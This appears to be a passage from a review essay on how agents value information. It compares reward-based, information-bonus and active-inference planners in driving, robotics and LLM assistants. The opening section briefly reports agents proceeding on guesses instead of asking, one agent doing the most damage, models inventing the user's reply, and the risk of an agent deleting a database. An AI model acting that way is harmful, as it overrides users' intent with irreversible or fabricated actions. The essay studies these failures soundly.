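DeepSeek-v4 asked questions least often, completed the most tasks safely and also did the most damage. A score that counted only completed tasks would favour it. The program that runs the model also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its maker's own program as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect this is because the first program has a ready-made tool for asking questions. Their tests counted a question as the end of a run, so they don't measure how many tasks the agents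 would have completed after an answer.

A wrong guess is harder to notice in a long research report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave three research agents questions with details removed, based on what real researchers had left out of their first attempts. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 13% to 18% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and the other two agents asked at most 2% of the time. Scores against the original questions fell by 26% to 65%, but citations were no less accurate. In one case, the researchers removed the mention of the operation from a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and the answer shifted to bleeding in the lungs.

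Some of this fall was unavoidable, because no agent could reliably guess the missing details. Runs that ended with the agent asking a question presumably scored badly too, since nobody replied. Scores generally fell more for agents that stated their assumptions and carried on than for those that didn't notice anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when the user's question is especially unclear, which is also when they most need to ask.

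### Training models to ask

Developers may be discouraging models from asking questions through their choice of benchmarks. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) points out that BFCL Multi-Turn, a well-known benchmark for tool use, gives no credit for asking, so a model that checks before taking an irreversible action scores no better for it.

Training can change this behaviour considerably. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first.

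An assistant that asks more often also needs to ask good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model with one reward for asking at the right time and another for how much information the question brings. Without the timing reward, the model missed many more ambiguous requests. Without the information reward, it still asked at roughly the right times, but its final answers were worse. Some questions failed because the model made up the user's reply or restated the request without asking anything. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) adds that a model must use the reply and stop at the right time.

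Better questions can reduce the burden on users without lowering the success rate. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that were relevant to a software task and that the user was likely to be able to answer. The model completed 36.8% of tasks, matching GPT-5, while asking an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1. But the user was simulated, and the number of questions is only a rough measure of burden, since one question that requires a programmer to search old records could take longer to answer than five yes-or-no questions.

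Users seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code tend to approve each step, while experienced users let it run and interrupt when something goes wrong. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Relying on interruptions makes sense when mistakes are easy to spot and undo, but interrupting doesn't help once the agent has deleted a database.

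## How the cases put a price on information

An assistant that asks a question takes up its user's time, and a car that nudges into someone's lane gives up some safety and comfort. The nine cases also differ in who learns something and how the planner decides whether it is worth learning. Where a case includes several systems, the table describes the main one.

| Case | Whose uncertainty falls | Action | How information is priced | What it costs | Real people tested? |
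|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and a driver who may be distracted | The car's | Nudging, braking, inching forward | Information gain against driving reward, with a chosen weight | Some safety, and the driver's comfort | Eight, in a simulator |
| Car and pedestrian | The car's | Approaching without stopping | Task reward alone | Harder braking later | No, a manikin |
| Kitchen robot | The robot's | Steps that leave the cook a revealing one | Expected change in belief, with a chosen weight | Turns that may not help the meal | Only a researcher |
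| People grasping a bottle | The partner's | Exaggerated reach | Partner's doubt against departure from ordinary movement | Awkwardness | Yes |
| Leader and follower in a maze | The leader's in the model, the follower's in effect | Longer route | Expected free energy | Two extra steps | No |
| Robot arm | The observer's | Curved reach | Probability the observer gives the true goal, with a limit on the path's cost | Longer path | Yes, online and with a real robot |
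| Two drivers at an intersection | The asking driver's | A look or gesture | Expected free energy | A fixed effort | No |
| Robots that cannot talk | Each robot's, and its teammates' in effect | Exaggerated path | Expected free energy | Longer path | No people involved |
| Assistant | The assistant's | Question | Task reward alone | The user's time | No, simulated users |

The cases value information in three ways. First, the pedestrian car and the assistant have only a task reward. Second, the attention-testing car and the kitchen robot add a reward for information, with a chosen weight. The theory of the bottle task and the robot arm's planner make a similar trade-off, but the belief involved is someone else's. Third, the maze agents, the two drivers and the robot team use expected free energy.

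### One merge under three rules

The merging driver from the first section gains 10 points from a successful merge, loses 30 from a failed one, and can give up 1 point to probe for a reading that is 90% reliable. If only the task reward counts, the driver probes when the chance that the other driver will yield is between one third and about 93%, so it does not probe at 98%.

A reward for information can change this. A probe at 98% still yields about 0.049 bits, so if each bit earns more than about 20 points, the reward exceeds the probe's cost of 1, and the driver probes even though the answer can't change the choice.

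A smaller weight leads to different mistakes. Many planners with an information reward, including the attention-testing car, score fixed sequences of actions. These sequences can't include going after one reading and waiting after another, so the weight has to account for the whole value of the information. Such a planner needs about 6.3 points per bit to probe drivers with up to a 93% chance of yielding. But a probe yields as much information at 7% as at 93%, so the planner will also probe drivers with only a 7% chance. With 2.1 points per bit, it correctly stops probing below one third, but it also stops above two thirds and so misses the case at 75%, where the information is most valuable.

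Expected free energy expresses preferences as log-probabilities, so we have to decide how many nats a point is worth. If a point is worth 1 nat, a bit of information is worth 0.69 points. The most information the probe can provide is then worth 0.37 points, which is less than the number of points given up to probe. If a point is worth 0.03 nats, a bit is worth 23 points.

| Rule | Probes when the chance of yielding is between |
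|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 33% and 93% |
| 2.1 points per bit | 33% and 67% |
| 6.3 points per bit | 7% and 93% |
| 23 points per bit | 2% and 98% |
| Expected free energy, 1 nat per point | Never probes |
| Expected free energy, 0.03 nats per point | 2% and 98% |

All rows except the first assume a planner that scores fixed sequences, and they ignore what the merge itself would reveal. The two versions of expected free energy keep the payoffs in the same proportions but scale them differently. One treats a successful merge as 22,000 times as probable as waiting, and the other as 1.35 times. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the general rule that multiplying the preferences by λ gives information a weight of 1/λ. Expected free energy therefore only appears to fix the weight, because whoever chooses the scale of the preferences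 also chooses the weight.

### Paying only for useful answers

The best argument for using task reward alone is that it already accounts for everything that matters to the task. Wei compares a planner that accounts for future updates to its belief with one that plans as if its belief will never change. The first planner's expected reward is never lower, and the difference between the two expected rewards is the value of information. Adding a bonus for information can only pull the planner away from the best policy.

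The main objection is that exact planning is rarely possible, and approximations that need less computation can remove the benefit of learning. One common approximation, Q-MDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step without the agent doing anything to resolve it, so the agent has no reason to seek information. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, tested it on a grid with two goals, only one of which held a reward. A cue at the end of a dead-end corridor showed which goal held the reward. The Q-MDP agent visited the cue in 1% of 200 trials and reached the right goal in 36.5%, although it could look further ahead than the agents that did seek information.

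### Paying by the bit

A weighted information reward is much easier to compute, and its cost can have a limit. Wang and colleagues, whose car keeps a larger safety margin while it is uncertain, proved such a limit. They measure how well the car knows the other driver's character by its *clarity*, 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate). The remaining ambiguity is 1 minus the clarity. Each time the car plans, the extra cost it accepts in order to learn is at most

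weight × remaining ambiguity + solver error

The car chooses the plan with the lowest total of ordinary cost and weighted ambiguity. Learning can't remove more ambiguity than there is, so the most extra cost the car will accept to learn is the weight times the current ambiguity. With an invented weight of 4, the car would accept up to 2 points of extra cost when the variance is 1, but only 0.19 when it is 0.05.

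This answers the worry that such a car will keep giving up a lot for information after it has learned enough. But the limit covers only losses in the car's own objective, so it doesn't protect the other driver. The proof also assumes that the driver's character stays fixed, and it doesn't show that the information was useful. In the merge at 98%, where the entropy is 0.14 bits, similar reasoning at 23 points per bit would allow the driver to lose up to about 3 points on a useless probe.

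The main objection to rewarding an agent for each bit of information it gains is that the information may not affect its choices. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy, 2021) illustrates this with a car that doesn't know how altruistic another driver is. One move earns the car 5 points if the driver cooperates, and another earns at most 1. The car tries the first move and the driver cooperates. It now knows that it can get 5 points every time, so nothing else it could learn would change its choice. But trying the second move would still narrow down the driver's altruism, and the information gain from doing so has risen from 0.45 to 0.60 nats.

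Geary and colleagues propose instead rewarding the expected change in the car's rewards, added up over all its possible moves. In this example, the bonus for the second move falls from 1.25 to 0.41. It should fall to zero, because the remaining 0.41 comes from learning what the second move is worth, which is no use to a car that will always choose the first.

In another simulation, a car changed lanes. Merging ahead of the other driver earned 3 points if that driver gave way and lost 10 if not, while merging behind earned 1. An exploratory move, such as a nudge, earned 2 or lost 1. When the other driver was altruistic, a car with no information reward merged behind immediately. A car rewarded for information gain nudged and saw the driver slow down, but still merged behind because its bonus for exploring had shrunk before it was sure enough to merge ahead. The car with the new bonus explored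 for longer and merged ahead. When the driver was selfish, however, this car also tried to merge ahead before giving up, although a failed attempt counts as reckless under its rewards.

This is weaker evidence for the new bonus than it seems. Geary and colleagues set the weight to 1 for both bonuses, but the new one is measured in points and tends to be larger than information gain. With a higher weight, the car rewarded for information gain might have explored for just as long. Also, the car with no information reward considered only its immediate payoff. Over two rounds with the same rewards, merging behind twice earns 2 points. Nudging first earns 0.5 on average and the second round then earns 3 or 1 with equal probability, so the average total is 2.5. A car that planned one round further ahead would therefore have explored with task reward alone.

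An information reward can also count uncertainty that hardly matters. Chakravarty and colleagues add the entropy of the driver's intention to the entropy of how the driver might carry out each intention. As printed, their formula doesn't weight the second part by how likely each intention is. If the car is 99% sure the driver isn't aggressive, the formula still counts in full the uncertainty about how an aggressive driver would behave. The standard formula for joint entropy would count it a hundredth as much.

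Some researchers calculate the weight instead of tuning it. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that puts enough weight on information will eventually learn the truth and keep its total losses within a known limit. The weight must be at least the lowest ratio of expected cost to information gain among the available actions. For the merging driver at 98%, if only the probe is informative and we count only its cost of 1, that ratio is just over 20 points per bit, the same weight that leads the driver to make a useless probe. The guarantee suits a long series of experiments, where each answer remains useful, better than it suits merging, where the other driver may be gone in seconds.

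*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) adjusts the weight during the task, raising it when information is scarce relative to its cost and lowering it as the agent approaches a desired level of certainty. The designer does not set the weight directly but still has to decide how much certainty is enough.

### A weight hidden in the preferences

Active inference researchers see the common unit for preferences and information as a strength. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) argues that preferences limit information seeking, because the agent considers only plans that promise something of value. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), expected free energy meets the standards of both Bayesian decision theory (choosing the best expected payoff) and optimal experimental design (choosing the most informative observation). But the most informative action often doesn't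 have the best payoff, and the agent's choice then depends on the scale of its preferences.

Kouw proved that expected free energy is the special case in which information has a weight of exactly 1. On the grid with the cue, an agent using expected free energy never visited the cue and reached the right goal in 45% of trials. Its preferences gave a probability of 0.998 to a reward, 0.001 to a loss and 0.001 to no reward yet. A step without a reward therefore scored −6.9 nats, the same as a loss, while a blind guess at a goal scored about −3.5 on average. Reading the cue could add at most 0.69 nats per step, too little to offset a step without a reward, so the agent went straight to the nearest goal.

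Kouw then changed the preferences so that guessing blindly was worse than waiting. The same planner now visited the cue in every trial and reached the right goal in 199 of 200. The change was more than a rescaling, because the earlier preferences had made a loss and a delay equally bad. Still, both sets of preferences describe a reward-seeking agent, and a designer could easily have written either.

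Kouw's own planner requires a minimum amount of information and solves for the weight needed to meet it. In the main grid test, no plan could provide that much, so the weight rose to Kouw's upper limit of 1,000. The agent always visited the cue but reached the right goal in only 84% of trials, because it sometimes dithered in the corridor afterwards. The minimum comes from the entropy of the preferences, so the way they are written matters here too.

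The scale also affects what researchers can prove. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that minimising expected free energy maximises reward in the limit of extremely sharp preferences, where the weight on information shrinks to nothing. Even then, the standard method maximises reward only one step ahead. A newer version, sophisticated active inference, plans for later choices and maximises reward over longer periods. But Wei points out that it already counts the benefit of learning and then adds a reward for information. Unless the preferences are sharp enough, the agent may gather too much information.

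Wei's strongest argument for the standard version is that its information term partly makes up for what a fixed plan ignores. Wei proves a limit on how far an agent with a fixed plan can fall short of the best policy, and the limit is tighter with the information term than without it. However, the proof assumes that every action yields at least 2 nats of information. The merging driver, the maze leader and the two drivers at the intersection each face a question with two possible answers, which can yield at most 0.69 nats, so the proof doesn't cover them. The approximation may still work well in these cases.

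The agent's model of the world can also make the information term irrelevant. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* examines a common type of model in which quantities change linearly and measurement errors follow a bell curve. If the errors are equally large everywhere, the agent expects to learn the same amount from every action. The information term then adds the same number to every plan's score, so it can't affect the choice.

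### Where expected free energy comes from

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) asked why an agent should minimise expected free energy. The usual argument is that an agent that minimises free energy when it perceives must also choose actions that will keep free energy low, and that because the future is uncertain, it minimises the expected amount. Millidge and colleagues showed that expected free energy differs from ordinary free energy averaged over possible futures.

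Ordinary free energy includes a penalty for changing beliefs, which the agent accepts only if the change explains its observations better. Millidge and colleagues extended this formula to future observations and called the result the *free energy of the future*. The penalty remains, and the average change in belief is the information gain, so they conclude that an agent minimising this quantity would explore as little as possible. The two quantities are related by

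expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

On this account, the reward for information doesn't follow from minimising free energy. It is in the formula because the definition puts it there.

Millidge and colleagues proposed a third quantity, the *free energy of the expected future*, which measures how far the future the agent predicts diverges from the one it wants. We can compare all three using the lights from the maze section, where the agent has no favourite colour. If its preferences cover only observations, as they did there, the scores in bits are as follows (lower is better).

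| Light | Expected free energy | Free energy of the future | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.47 | 1 | 0 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stuck on green | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With preferences written this way, the free energy of the future makes the agent indifferent to information, not averse to it. This still supports the main criticism, since the agent has no reason to prefer the reliable light. But the proposed replacement can't distinguish the reliable light from the random one. It adds a term that favours unpredictable observations, which Millidge and colleagues describe as exploratory, but here that term cancels the reliable light's advantage. They object to the claim that the theory requires expected free energy, not to its use.

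Other active inference researchers justify expected free energy through physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) uses it to specify the most likely path of a system that acts on its surroundings. On this view, expected free energy describes what such systems tend to do, so nobody has to choose it as a goal. Wei notes that this derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose future actions and observations are equally uncertain, and that it is still an open question whether real environments meet this condition.

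*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) replies more directly. It keeps ordinary free energy but adds *epistemic priors* to the agent's model. These give higher probability to plans that could lead to many different states, and to states that produce clear observations. Minimising ordinary free energy then gives expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. A 2025 version with the same title called this result the "Expected Free Energy Theorem". *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the result to agents that are still learning how their world works, and adds a correction because ordinary free energy would otherwise reward them for choosing actions more randomly.

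These derivations show that a planner can get expected free energy from the same calculation it uses for perception, but not that an agent must have epistemic priors. Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors that produce the desired result, so the reward for information is still built in, but in the model instead of the objective. The priors also depend on beliefs the agent is still working out, so they aren't prior knowledge in the ordinary sense. Kouw similarly objects to treating what an agent wants from its planning as something it already knows about the world.

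A designer can still use expected free energy, which may work well whatever its origin, but has to justify the weight that measure gives to information.

### Two kinds of action or two functions

All three rules separate what an action achieves from what it reveals. One published objection to Kirsh and Maglio's distinction between pragmatic and epistemic actions is that the two overlap too much to be types of action in the same sense. People usually seek information for some practical purpose, so "pragmatic" may describe action in general rather than one type of it. "Epistemic" also becomes too broad to be useful if it covers a walk to a shop just because the walker sees the street on the way.

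In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) goes further and argues that robots should treat everything they do in an interaction as both pragmatic and epistemic. Jung argues that the meaning of an action depends partly on how the other person responds, whereas roboticists often assume that behaviour expresses a hidden mental state that an observer can decode. For example, a raised hand becomes a greeting when someone greets back, and until then the robot can't be sure that it has greeted anyone. Each action therefore also tests the robot's understanding of the situation, and the robot should be ready to correct itself if the response is unexpected.

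This is good advice for design, because a robot that ignores responses will miss its own mistakes. But it doesn't show that all actions are equally informative. In Zhu and colleagues' merge, for example, a car that keeps its distance learns nothing about the other driver. Jung also wants robots to rely less on inferring hidden states, and cites driving research by Sadigh and colleagues as a promising example. But the car in that research tests a driver's attention to infer a hidden state. Jung's argument is conceptual and includes no experiment.

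If epistemic actions were a separate class, people might be able to recognise them by sight. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed people shaking a closed box to work out either how many objects it held or what shape they were. Other people watched two silent videos of each player and judged which video showed which task, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

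| Experiment | What was in the box | Observers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or 15 coins, or one large solid | 76.2% |
| 2 | Harder versions of the same | 65.9% |
| 3 | 20 small cubes in both rounds | 63.7% |
| 4 | Same as in 3, with minimal instructions for observers | 63.7% |

In the second experiment, only 4 of 18 players guessed correctly in both rounds, but observers could tell the rounds apart even for players who had been wrong both times, so they must have been responding to the attempt to learn, whether or not it succeeded. The third experiment rules out the possibility that they were just noticing how different contents moved. Players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape. In a fifth experiment, Croom and colleagues asked observers why people were shaking the boxes, and 75% mentioned trying to find something out.

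These results show that people can often see what someone is trying to learn, but they leave open whether people can distinguish epistemic actions from pragmatic ones, because nobody in the videos shook a box for another reason, such as mixing its contents. Croom and colleagues leave that test to future work. If people have the same ability on the road, a driver might recognise a nudge as a test and respond to the test instead of the traffic, which would make the result harder to interpret.

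It makes more sense to treat epistemic and pragmatic as two functions that an action can have to different degrees. To separate them, we can ask what the action would be worth if the agent couldn't use what it observed. At even odds, the merging driver's probe is worth 2 if the driver can use the observation and −1 if not, so its epistemic part is worth 3. When the kitchen robot fetches a spoon, both parts can be positive. For a signal, we can ask whether the sender would still move that way if the partner already knew the answer. In the bottle experiment, leaders exaggerated their movements less when nobody needed a signal.

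"Epistemic action" is a useful name for an action that the agent would not take if it yielded no information, which is close to what Kirsh and Maglio meant by an action's primary function. But how much the information is worth depends on the rule used to value it, so a probe that is worthwhile to one planner may be pointless to another.
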